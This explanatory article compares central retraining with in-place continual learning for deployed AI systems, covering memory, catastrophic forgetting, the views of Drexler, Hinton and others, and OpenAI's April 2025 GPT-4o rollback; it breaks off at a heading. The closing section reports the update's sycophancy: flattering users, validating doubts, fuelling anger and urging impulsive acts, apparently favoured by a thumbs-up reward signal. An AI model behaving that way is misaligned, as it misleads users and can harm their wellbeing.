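# Central retraining and in-place learning: two ways for deployed AI systems to learn from use

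## How a deployed AI system can learn from use

An AI system is deployed once people outside the development team rely on it for real work. Most of today's chatbots and coding assistants run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. A deployed system can learn from use in two ways. Its developer can gather records of many conversations and tasks, train a new version on them and give that version to every user. Or each running copy can change itself as it works. Continual learning is the usual name for learning that happens during deployment and persists, wherever the system stores the result.

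CodeBot, an invented coding assistant in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), illustrates why people want deployed AI systems to learn from use. If CodeBot's training ended in January, it has no information about a software library released in March, and it can repeat a mistake in a team's code even after the team has corrected it a hundred times. How a developer fixes this affects whether all copies of CodeBot keep behaving alike and whether anyone can test what CodeBot learns before people depend on it.

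### Weights, training steps, checkpoints and instances

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that computes with them, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains. The numbers mean little to a human reader. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* gives −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191 as typical examples. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little. OpenAI gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model fills the blank more or less at random. After many small adjustments, it favors likely words such as "right" or "around".

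One such adjustment is called a training step. It usually involves measuring the model's error on an example, calculating the gradient (the rate at which the error would change as each weight changes), and moving each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, and its output is *w* times its input. If *w* is 0.5 and the training example has an input of 2 and a correct output of 3, the model's output is 1 and the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient is 2 × (output − correct output) × input = 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8. Because the gradient is negative, raising *w* lowers the error. The developer picks a learning rate, say 0.05, which sets the size of the step. The new weight is 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9, which raises the output to 1.8 and lowers the squared error to 1.44. More steps would bring *w* close to 1.5, where the error is zero.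 Training a language model adjusts billions of weights together in this way, using an error measure that is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next.

A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, which a developer can test, copy, release or restore. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation and task. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in a comment reposted by the software developer Willison (2024) that every server loads the same model file, and that the file never changes after loading. Weights that stay fixed during use are called frozen. Two instances with identical frozen weights can still answer the same question differently, because the software picks words partly at random. They are interchangeable if swapping one for the other makes no difference to the work apart from this random variation.

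### Where the system keeps what it has learned

If a user types "My name is Maria" to a chatbot, the system could keep that fact in the conversation, in a memory file, in a small set of add-on weights or in the main weights.

Keeping it in the conversation requires no special mechanism. The model receives the earlier text of the chat as input for each new reply, so it can use Maria's name. This input can be long. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, accepted about two million tokens (words or parts of words), or some 25 novels, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer. A model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its input. But it loses what it learned when the text drops out of the input. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) lists this among the main gaps in existing models, which do not effectively transfer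 what they take from context into their long-term parameters.

A memory file lasts beyond a single conversation because the software saves a note about Maria outside the model and copies it into the input of later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can draw on saved notes, past chats, files and connected apps, and it can use a name from the user or the account. Users can correct or delete the notes, but to remove a fact completely, they must delete both the note and the chat where it first came up.

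A chatbot that greets Maria by name has usually not changed any of its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes this point about ChatGPT, which looks the name up while its weights stay the same. But OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information to improve its models when a personal account has the setting "Improve the model for everyone" switched on. The message in which Maria gave her name can then be both stored as a note and used to train a later checkpoint.

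Memory systems have become more elaborate than a list of notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reads past chats and revises what ChatGPT has stored, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a feature for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. It reads an existing memory store and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then creates a new store for the agent to consult, merging duplicate notes, replacing outdated ones and adding new observations.

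An adapter is a small set of extra trainable weights added to a model's frozen main weights. Transformer estimates that a common kind of adapter takes up about as much storage as a short phone video.

Learning in the main weights changes the model most deeply and is the hardest to undo. A developer who finds a harmful document in a memory store can delete it. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that no one yet has a reliable way to remove one harmful lesson from a model's parameters, because the lesson isn't stored there as a separate item. The surest remedy is rollback, which replaces the current weights with an earlier checkpoint and loses whatever else the model had learned since.

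### The two designs, step by step

Central retraining keeps use and training apart:

1. The developer trains a checkpoint, freezes it, tests it and releases it.
2. Users work with instances of it, and the developer stores interaction data: what users asked, what the system did and how they reacted.
3. The developer selects and cleans these records and trains a new checkpoint on them.
4. The developer tests the new checkpoint and decides whether to release it.
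5. All instances switch to the new checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

In-place learning removes that separation:

1. The developer trains, tests and releases a checkpoint.
2. An instance does a piece of work, for example by suggesting a line of code.
3. The user accepts the suggestion, rejects it or corrects it.
4. The system turns that reaction into a training step and changes the instance's weights.
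5. The instance does its next piece of work with the changed weights, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for as long as it is in use.

In-place learning is faster because a correction can affect the very next suggestion. Under central retraining, the same correction may not take effect until the next release, months later, and only if it is selected for the training data. The disadvantage of in-place learning is that the weights in use no longer match the weights that were tested. An instance whose weights differ from the released checkpoint is called a fork, and the gradual movement of its behaviour away from the tested version is called drift.

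### Catastrophic forgetting

Both designs run into catastrophic forgetting, which *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) defines as the loss of proficiency on old tasks that comes with learning new ones. Researchers first saw the problem in very small neural networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that it gets worse in larger language models.

A model with two weights can show how learning a new task can undo an old one. Its output is the first weight times the first input, plus the second weight times the second input. Task A has inputs of 1 and 1 and a correct output of 2. Training from zero brings both weights to 1, which solves the task. Task B has inputs of 1 and 0 and a correct output of 3. The second weight has no influence on task B, so training changes only the first, from 1 to 3. The model now solves task B, but its output on task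 A has gone from 2 to 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but training on task B alone can't reach them because it leaves the second weight at 1.

An article by IBM groups the remedies into three types. Replay mixes old examples, or imitations of them, with the new ones; in the two-weight model, alternating between the tasks leads to weights of 3 and −1. Regularization limits how far the weights that mattered for earlier tasks can move. Its best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. These limits can also block new learning. In the same model, holding the first weight near 1 preserves task A but makes task B impossible to learn. The third type adds capacity for new skills and leaves the old weights unchanged.

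These remedies are easier to apply centrally, because a developer has the old training data and can discard a checkpoint that has lost too much. An article in Transformer describes blending old data with new as a working remedy, so it overstates the burden when it also says that an update requires retraining on everything the model learned before plus the new material. An instance that learns alone has only the data from its own work, unless someone also supplies old examples. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the usual results of updating weights at runtime as either catastrophic forgetting or very small changes, because one instance gathers so little useful data. The refusals and cautions that a developer trained in for safety are also at risk, because they are stored in the same weights as everything else.

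### Two separate questions

Two questions apply to every case of learning from use: whether the copies remain interchangeable, and whether anyone can check a learned change before it is used or spreads. A release gate is a test or review that a learned change must pass before use.

These are two separate questions, because a system can have either shared weights or a check without the other. The answer to both is yes for ordinary central retraining and no for the simplest in-place learning. The invented cases below cover all four combinations.

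| | Release gate before use | No release gate |
|---|---|---|
| **Instances share weights** | A developer trains one checkpoint on pooled records, tests it and releases it to everyone. | A developer trains on pooled feedback and sends each result straight to all users. |
| **Instances have different weights** | Each hospital's copy trains on that hospital's cases, and staff test the new weights before doctors use them. | Each team's copy of CodeBot changes after every correction and goes on working. |

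In its account of CodeBot, the Oxford group does not specify whether all users share one changing model or each team has its own. Either way, the model that people use in the sixth month differs from the one that evaluators tested. If each team has its own model, the teams' models also come to differ from one another.

Memory also raises both questions, even when the weights are frozen. Two instances of one checkpoint can do the same job differently if one has a year of notes on the customer and the other has none. A developer can easily remove that difference by copying the notes, and several agents can work from one store at the same time, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. To make one fork match another, however, someone has to copy the weights themselves.

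A release gate can also apply to memory. When an Anthropic dream reorganizes a memory store, it leaves the original untouched and writes a new one, which a developer can inspect and then either attach to future sessions or delete. This gate is optional and covers only the reorganized store. Agents also write notes as they work. Anthropic provides an audit log of these notes and the option to restore an earlier version, but both help only after the notes are written. Similarly, ChatGPT users can read and correct a summary of what the system has already stored, but OpenAI warns that the summary may leave things out.

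### What the leading laboratories do now

By late November 2026, no public evidence had emerged that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google offers a general-purpose model whose main weights change in place as customers use it.

OpenAI's description of its own practice fits central retraining. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI says that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may still use the whole conversation for training. By default, it does not train on data from its business products or API. OpenAI also says that it reduces the amount of personal information in the data before training, which implies that conversations are processed before they are used to update the weights.

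None of this is an explicit promise that the weights stay fixed between releases. The clearest statements that they stay fixed come from outside the companies. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that deployed models from OpenAI and Anthropic learn nothing from their conversations and change only through separate updates, though it added that the companies disclose little about how often they make those updates. Clinton's remark about the frozen file came from inside Anthropic, but it dates from April 2024.

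Anthropic's newer products are at least consistent with it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming, which the company launched for agents in May 2026 as a way to curate memories. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reports that in August the company let Claude's users see, edit and delete everything in the chatbot's memory, topic by topic. Deleting information on request is practical when it is stored as notes, but would be very hard if it were stored in a model's weights.

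Google has published the research closest to a change of course. On 27 October 2026, its researchers presented a "sleep" phase in which a model moves recently acquired information into its long-term weights. Part of that phase is, confusingly, also called "dreaming". Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* predicts that Google will eventually build parts of the method into products. It also reports that the experiments used small open models from the Qwen family, not Google's Gemini, and that the researchers gave no plans for deployment. The new facts in those experiments came from documents, not from users' chats. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a November 2026 preprint in which an open model edited some of its own weights is also research, not a product.

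Some people at the laboratories expected faster progress. Early in 2026, Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year. So far, customers have mostly received better memory. That may be enough for many purposes. *When Memories Get Good* argues that long inputs and good notes can replace weight updates in most practical work, though it presents no experiment to settle the matter. Developers also have a commercial reason for caution. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says that customers trust a model with static weights because what worked yesterday should work today, whereas a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users.

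Smaller companies already sell frequent retraining to individual customers. Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees, lets a customer connect an open-source model to its applications and collect data on how well the model performs. The platform then retrains the model automatically on that data, Inc. Russia reports. Customers include Harvey and Rogo, which use it for contract analysis and company valuation. The founders say people keep control of the training. Each customer can end up with different weights, even though the learning follows the gather-and-train pattern.

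## Two proposals: pool the experience, or let each agent keep learning

The debate over whether AI systems should pool their experience or learn separately predates ChatGPT and Trajectory's platform. The engineer Eric Drexler made the case for pooling in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report published in January 2019 by the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University. In 2026, three researchers in Alberta took the other side, arguing that an AI system should keep learning for as long as people use it. Both sides use "agent" to mean any AI system that acts in some environment, including a self-driving car. They disagree less than they appear to, because a system can keep learning without each copy learning separately.

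### Drexler's case for pooling

People can't easily separate doing a job from learning it. A surgeon improves by operating, and a trainee needs years of instruction and practice to acquire the same skill. Drexler argues that discussions of AI since Alan Turing have tacitly assumed that machines learn this way too, so people imagine an AI agent as an individual that learns from its own experience.

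Software can perform a task competently without continuing to learn. Drexler illustrates this with an imagined expert who can no longer form long-term memories but can still solve hard problems. Developers rely on this whenever they train a model and then release a version that no longer changes. They can also train a model on the experience of any number of other copies and deliver the resulting skill as a download. Drexler sees a safety benefit in separating learning from action, because developers can keep each released version fixed and avoid the potential instability of a system that changes.

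Pooling is common even within training. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent according to the rewards its actions earn, typically runs many copies of the agent in parallel and combines their results. Drexler points out that a copy in such a system does not learn from "its own" experience. Some copies may take actions that lower their own reward because the results improve the training of all the copies.

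His main example is the self-driving car. When he wrote, Tesla was building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware and pooling their driving experience, a practice called fleet learning. He argued that cars that learned only from their own driving could not compete in performance or safety.

The advantage grows with the number of agents, N. Suppose, with invented figures, that a skill takes a million hours of driving to learn and that each car drives 1,000 hours a year. A car that learns alone needs 1,000 years, and adding more such cars doesn't shorten that time. A fleet of 100,000 cars that pools its experience collects a million hours in less than four days. The training cost per car also falls in proportion to the size of the fleet, so a $50 million training run comes to $500 per car.

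Pooling experience also makes better use of people's time. If an agent had to ask a person for advice in every new situation, supervising it might be intolerable. When many agents share the answers, each one has to ask far less often. A user who corrects one copy also improves all the others, so each user runs into fewer errors. According to Drexler, if developers promptly fix the cause of each new error, the chance that any particular agent among N will encounter a given error is at most 1 in N.

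That limit depends on how quickly the developers release upgrades. With monthly releases, many cars could make the same mistake before the fix arrives. Pooling also spreads a bad lesson as efficiently as a good one, since every car receives the same upgrade. Drexler proposes testing each upgrade before release, which is practical because there is only one new version to test.

Drexler limits his conclusion to agents that share similar tasks. Self-driving cars fit this condition well, because most of what a car learns about cyclists in Phoenix also holds in Dallas. Contract drafting fits it less well, because one law firm's preferred way of drafting may be useless or even harmful at another.

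### Hinton on sharing between copies

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton explains why digital systems can pool what they learn so easily. Digital computers can run exact copies of one model, so thousands of copies can each study a different dataset and share the results by averaging. This is harder for analog hardware that, like a brain, makes use of the quirks of its own components. What such hardware learns works only on that hardware and is lost when it fails. A younger machine can take over the knowledge only by imitating the older one's outputs, which is slow.

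CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton's description of the procedure. Each copy of the model calculates how its weights should change to absorb the data it has seen. All the copies then change their weights by the average of these amounts. For a model with a trillion weights, the copies exchange on the order of a trillion bits.

For example, three copies of a model might each have a single weight of 0.5. Training on each copy's own data would change the first copy's weight by +0.4, the second's by +0.1 and the third's by −0.2. The average change is +0.1, so all three copies move to 0.6 and remain identical. If each change comes from one ordinary training step on the same number of examples, a central trainer would get the same result from one step on all the examples together.

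Hinton's copies therefore learn separately only for a moment, and none keeps its own result. His argument supports Drexler's, but averaging does not test the new weights, so a developer would have to add a test. Averaging can also override what an individual copy learned. The third copy's own data alone would have lowered its weight, but averaging raised it.

### The case for agents that never stop learning

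Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, object to what they call the train-then-fix approach. Developers train a policy, meaning the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and then freeze it until its performance drops so far that they have to retrain it. This worked for AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, because the rules of Go don't change. The paper, written for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that most real environments are less obliging and gives four sources of change after deployment:

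- **The agent's own actions.** A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content can change what its users like.
- **Outside events.** Seasons, markets and regulations change, and hardware ages.
- **New goals.** The people in charge may change their priorities or add a safety rule.
- **New situations.** Some events lie outside anything in the training data, including rare disasters that the agent may treat as impossible.

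The argument applies to what the paper calls measurable deployment, in which the agent has too little capacity, data or computing power to find a perfect policy but still receives a usable signal of how well it is doing. For example, a coding assistant can record how often users accept its suggestions, and a ride-hailing platform can count completed rides. The paper accepts that learning can stop where a perfect policy is within reach, as with a program that has solved checkers and gains nothing from playing more.

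Behdin and colleagues build on a formal definition of a continual learning problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. An agent's learning rule turns its history of observations and actions into a policy. If no policy available to the agent is best for every future situation, the best learning rule keeps revising the policy. In a small simulation, a fixed policy for controlling a pendulum fails as friction builds up in the joint, while an agent that keeps learning maintains its performance.

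This is a good argument against freezing a policy forever, but few developers do that. The authors concede that periodic retraining also counts as a learning rule. They object that people usually decide when to retrain and on what, and they would let the agent decide instead. Their graph comparing the two, with a jagged line for periodic retraining and a steadier one for continual learning, shows what they expect rather than measurements.

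None of the four sources of change requires each copy to have its own weights. For example, when a new version of a software library comes out, every copy of a coding assistant needs to learn the same thing. Separate learning has an advantage only when the change, or the best response to it, differs between copies.

Behdin and colleagues advise developers to treat checkpoints as evolving rather than as a sequence of distinct versions, but a release gate needs a particular version to test. Instead of a gate, they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that can take over if the learner misbehaves. They also dispute the view that fixed policies are safer. Monitoring can limit the damage from a bad update, but it detects the problem only after the update is in use.

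### What Lyft's system shares

The paper's most detailed evidence of commercial success comes from the ride-hailing company Lyft. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* how Lyft rebuilt the software that assigns drivers to passengers. They call it the first documented ride-hailing system of its kind to learn in real time.

Every few seconds, the software collects the waiting requests and the available drivers, scores each possible pair and picks the set of pairs with the highest total. The scoring method is new. It estimates the value of being an available driver at a given place and time, which is the amount an average driver there will go on to earn. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am earns $300 before logging off and another earns $150, the estimate is $225. A trip scores well if the fare plus the value of the destination exceeds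 the value of staying put.

After each match, the software corrects its estimate. Leaving out some refinements, the update is

V(start) ← V(start) + α × [fare + γ^d × V(destination) − V(start)]

where V is the estimated value, α is the learning rate, d is the length of the trip and γ is a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later earnings. Suppose a driver leaves Oakland, valued at $225, on a $45 trip to a part of San Francisco valued at $200. If the discount for the length of the trip is 0.95, the trip is worth 45 + 0.95 × 200 = $235, which is $10 more than the estimate for Oakland. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises to $226. When a driver sits idle, the estimate falls a little.

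The estimates follow events closely. In Miami, driver values rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce. By the end of that week, they were again similar to the previous week's. Earlier systems of this type learned from many past trips and then stayed fixed for a long period, such as a week.

Lyft tested the new software for a month in each region by switching the whole system on and off by time period. It could not split users into two groups and compare them, because both groups would draw on the same drivers. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so each period had to last longer than four hours. With the new software on, requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, cancellations by riders fell by 3% and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the additional revenue at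 more than $30 million a year, and it introduced the system in all its markets in 2021.

These gains are substantial, but the experiment does not show how much of them came from continual learning. The older software used for comparison did not account for drivers' future earnings in this way, so a value estimate retrained once a week might have produced part of the same improvement. Behdin and colleagues credit the system's ability to adapt online, which is plausible given the Miami figures, but Lyft did not test the two changes separately.

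Lyft's drivers all follow the same model, as Azagirre and colleagues state, so no driver has a separate model that learns only from their own trips. The shared model takes location, time and vehicle type as inputs, so drivers in Oakland and Miami get different values from the same set of estimates. A trip by one driver changes the estimate for the next driver in the same place. Lyft therefore pools experience as Drexler proposes, with a delay of seconds, but without the test he calls for before each release.

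Lyft tested how well the learning method worked by switching it on and off for a month before adopting it everywhere, though nobody could review each later change to the estimates. The engineers also rejected deep neural networks because they considered them too opaque to run in real time in such a critical system. Their simpler formula lets staff display the current driver values as a map of the city. The engineers had a practical reason for caution, because an early version had overlooked some complexities of the marketplace and recommended poor matches in a considerable number of cases.

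The paper's other commercial example, the code-completion tool Cursor Tab, also gives its users a shared model, updated every couple of hours. Robots come closest to supporting separate learning. A simulator can't reproduce the exact friction, mass and wear of a physical robot, and two robots of the same make may wear differently. But Behdin and colleagues present this as an unsolved problem and describe no group of working robots that each keep learning on the job. They therefore have an argument for separate policies but no working example, and their commercial examples support frequent updates to one shared policy.

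### Patel's saxophone students

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, starts from a different complaint, that today's language models don't improve with practice as an employee does. In a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he imagines a teacher who allows each saxophone student only one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and gives the next student notes on what went wrong. No beginner will play well just from reading the notes, however good they become. Patel thinks users of language models are in the same position as the teacher, because they can improve only the text that the model receives. He returns to the students in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, where he concludes that experience must at some point accumulate in the brain.

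His evidence comes from more than a hundred hours of building tools for his podcast. When he rewrote a model's poor paragraphs and showed it the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can condense a long session into a summary to save space. Patel found that afterwards it often undid an optimization because the summary had left out the reason for making it.

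Patel's saxophone example may overstate his case for office work, because playing an instrument is a physical skill that is hard to put into words. He expects written summaries to work better in software engineering, which is largely text. *When Memories Get Good* disagrees with Patel about most practical work, and he offers no experiment to show how many jobs resemble playing the saxophone.

In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the gap between reinforcement learning and human learning is one of degree. He said models are worse than people at judging whether they have done something well and learn less from each attempt, but are improving at both. He thought ordinary further training with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks.

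Even if notes can't replace changes to the weights, as Patel argues, each copy may not need its own weights, and he doesn't claim that it does. In the 2025 essay, he expects copies of an AI to combine what they learn in different jobs, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. In the later essay, he distinguishes between updating one user's weights and merging many users' forks back into the main model. He thinks merging may be harder but expects developers to manage it. He also imagines a main model that changes every day based on millions of work sessions, which would be central retraining at a much faster pace.

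### When local learning wins

Drexler's condition that agents share similar tasks can be made precise with a simple statistical model. Suppose that N hospitals each want to know their own average recovery time after an operation, and that each has records of k patients. Patients vary around their hospital's true average with variance s². The hospitals' true averages vary around a common average with variance t². (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.)

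A hospital can use the average of its own patients, or it can use the average of all patients at all hospitals. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, derive the expected squared error of each choice:

- Local learning: s²/k
- Pooled learning: s²/(Nk) + t²(1 − 1/N)

The local error comes entirely from having too few patients. Pooling divides that error by N but adds a second error, because the average over all hospitals differs from the average at this one. The factor 1 − 1/N appears because the hospital's own patients are also in the pool.

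Local learning is better when s²/k < s²/(Nk) + t²(1 − 1/N). Subtracting s²/(Nk) from both sides gives (s²/k)(1 − 1/N) < t²(1 − 1/N), which simplifies to k > s²/t². The result doesn't depend on the number of hospitals, only on how many observations each one has and how large the differences between hospitals are compared with those between patients.

Let s² be 100 and t² be 1, so that recovery times typically differ by 10 days between patients and by one day between hospitals. The threshold is then 100 patients. The table shows the expected squared errors for 10 hospitals. It also includes a third choice, partial pooling, in which each hospital takes a weighted average of its own result and the pooled one.

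| Patients per hospital | Local | Pooled | Best mix | Weight on own result in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.092 | 91% |

With 10 patients, a hospital that works alone is typically off by about 3.2 days (the square root of 10), compared with 1.4 days with pooling. With 1,000 patients, working alone is more accurate, with an error of about 0.3 days compared with 0.95 with pooling. Adding hospitals does not change the threshold. With 1,000 hospitals, the pooled error is close to 1 day in every row, because pooling removes nearly all the noise but leaves the differences between hospitals. Drexler's gains from a larger N therefore apply to what the agents have in common.

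Partial pooling beats both extremes in every row. The best weight on a hospital's own result is k/(k + s²/t²), or k/(k + 100) with these numbers, so it rises as local data accumulate. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that, with the best weight, some pooling always has a lower expected error than purely local learning. In their model, accuracy therefore doesn't require choosing between the two pure designs. A rough equivalent for a language model would be a shared checkpoint with a small adapter for each customer. However, the copies would no longer be interchangeable, and a test of the shared checkpoint would not cover the adapters.

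### What the calculation leaves out

The hospitals in the table all have the same number of patients. Donahue and Kleinberg also work through a case with a threshold of 10 observations, in which two sites have 5 observations each and a third has 25. If all three pool fully instead of using only their own data, the error of each small site drops from 2 to 1.55, while that of the large site rises from 0.40 to 0.41. The small sites would do best by pooling only with each other, which would give each an error of 1.5, because the large site's data dominate the average of all three.

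Expected errors also hide what happens to unusual sites. A hospital whose true average is three days from the common one would have a squared error of about 9 in a very large pool. It would do better alone with as few as 12 patients, far below the general threshold of 100, but it can't know this in advance because it doesn't know how unusual it is.

The pooled estimate in the model is a single number for everyone, but a real shared model can respond to context. Lyft's shared model gives different values for Oakland and Miami without keeping a separate model for each driver. A shared language model can follow one firm's drafting style if the input includes that firm's documents. Pooling should therefore do better than the table shows if the relevant differences between sites fit into the input, though Patel argues that some of what a worker learns does not fit.

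The calculation also assumes that the true averages stay fixed, but Behdin and colleagues say the world keeps changing. If old records lose their value after a month, k includes only the last month's observations, and few sites may reach the threshold. Pooling then helps to detect a change that affects all sites, because N sites supply N times as many fresh observations as one. But it can hide a change at a single site, because that site's new data are only a small part of the total.

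Errors in the model are independent, so they cancel out as data accumulate. Errors in user feedback may instead be shared across users. If people everywhere tend to approve of answers that flatter them, a million approvals contain the same bias as a thousand, and neither pooled nor local learning removes it.

The formulas also leave out the cost of running and testing the models. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimates that a large model such as DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only when it generates more than about 2,400 texts at once from the same weights. A big company with its own fork might produce that much traffic, but a single user with a full set of personal weights might get less than a hundredth of the output from the same computing power. A developer can thoroughly test one shared checkpoint, but 10,000 forks that change every day would need 10,000 tests a day.

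## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. The update was ordinary central retraining, based partly on users' reactions to ChatGPT's answers. Drexler's case for pooling relies on testing each upgrade before release. OpenAI ran several tests on this update, but none prevented its release.

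The fault is usually called sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, reports that the model praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for mental health.

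### What went into the update

By then, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in ChatGPT in May 2024. For each update, engineers typically test many small changes separately and combine them in a single model. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal answers written by people or by other models. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that score its answers on whether they are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, among other things. The weight given to each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

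The April update changed how feedback was used, how memory worked and how recent the training data was. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how an extra signal can do this. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering answer 7, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. With the main signal alone, training favours the frank answer. If the thumbs signal makes up 30% of the total, the frank answer scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1 and the flattering one scores 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 9 = 7.6, so training favours the flattering answer. With these numbers, this happens whenever the thumbs signal makes up more than 20% of the total.

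It remains unclear how much the thumbs signal was to blame. OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second account, the company called its diagnosis an early assessment and said that each of the changes may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial on its own. It also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account compared the update with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs signal.

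### What the review checked

Before release, OpenAI tested the new model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of these checks tested for sycophancy, although OpenAI had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance.

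Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said it felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to release the update despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

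The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI uses such tests to compare thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers and patterns of use. It had just trained the model partly to earn better thumbs ratings, so good ratings in the test could simply mean that the training had worked, and could not show whether the answers users liked were also good for them.

The New York Times later gave a less flattering account of the decision, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Times text, carried in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, gives the version's internal name as HH. Four employees said that users in the trial preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible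 for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off. According to The Decoder's summary of the Times report, the team found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it to prioritize engagement.

The Times's account conflicts with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In the Times's version, reviewers found the fault and managers overruled them, whereas in OpenAI's, testers noticed only a symptom. Both accounts agree that some staff who talked to the model had doubts, and that the A/B results outweighed them.

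### Five days from release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable, and it ended about five days after the rollout began.

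The fast rollout exposed more people to the fault. OpenAI expanded the update from a small trial to all users in two days, leaving no group on the older model. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. This is an upper limit on how many people encountered the fault, because some of them will not have opened ChatGPT during those days. OpenAI had also expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so users had little warning that ChatGPT's behaviour might change.

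Because everyone had the same model, however, OpenAI fixed the fault for all users by replacing one checkpoint. Engineers did not have to work out whose copy had become sycophantic or how badly. Shared weights probably also helped with the diagnosis, since complaints from different users all concerned the same version.

If each user's copy had learned separately from that user's thumbs-up clicks, no single release would have made all the copies sycophantic. But many users might have made their own copies sycophantic, at different speeds, and OpenAI would have had no common version to test or withdraw. To undo this, it would have needed a saved checkpoint for each copy and a way to decide how far to roll each one back.

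A rollback also has limits under central retraining. It can only restore a version that already exists, and according to The Decoder, the March version that OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems. A rollback does not undo the effects of advice that people have already followed, or erase the ratings that users gave to flattering answers during those days, which could influence later training unless OpenAI excludes them. Developers also need time to notice a problem. OpenAI needed about two days of monitoring, and a developer that releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor has done with its coding models, would have released several more in that time.

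### An earlier warning from simulated users

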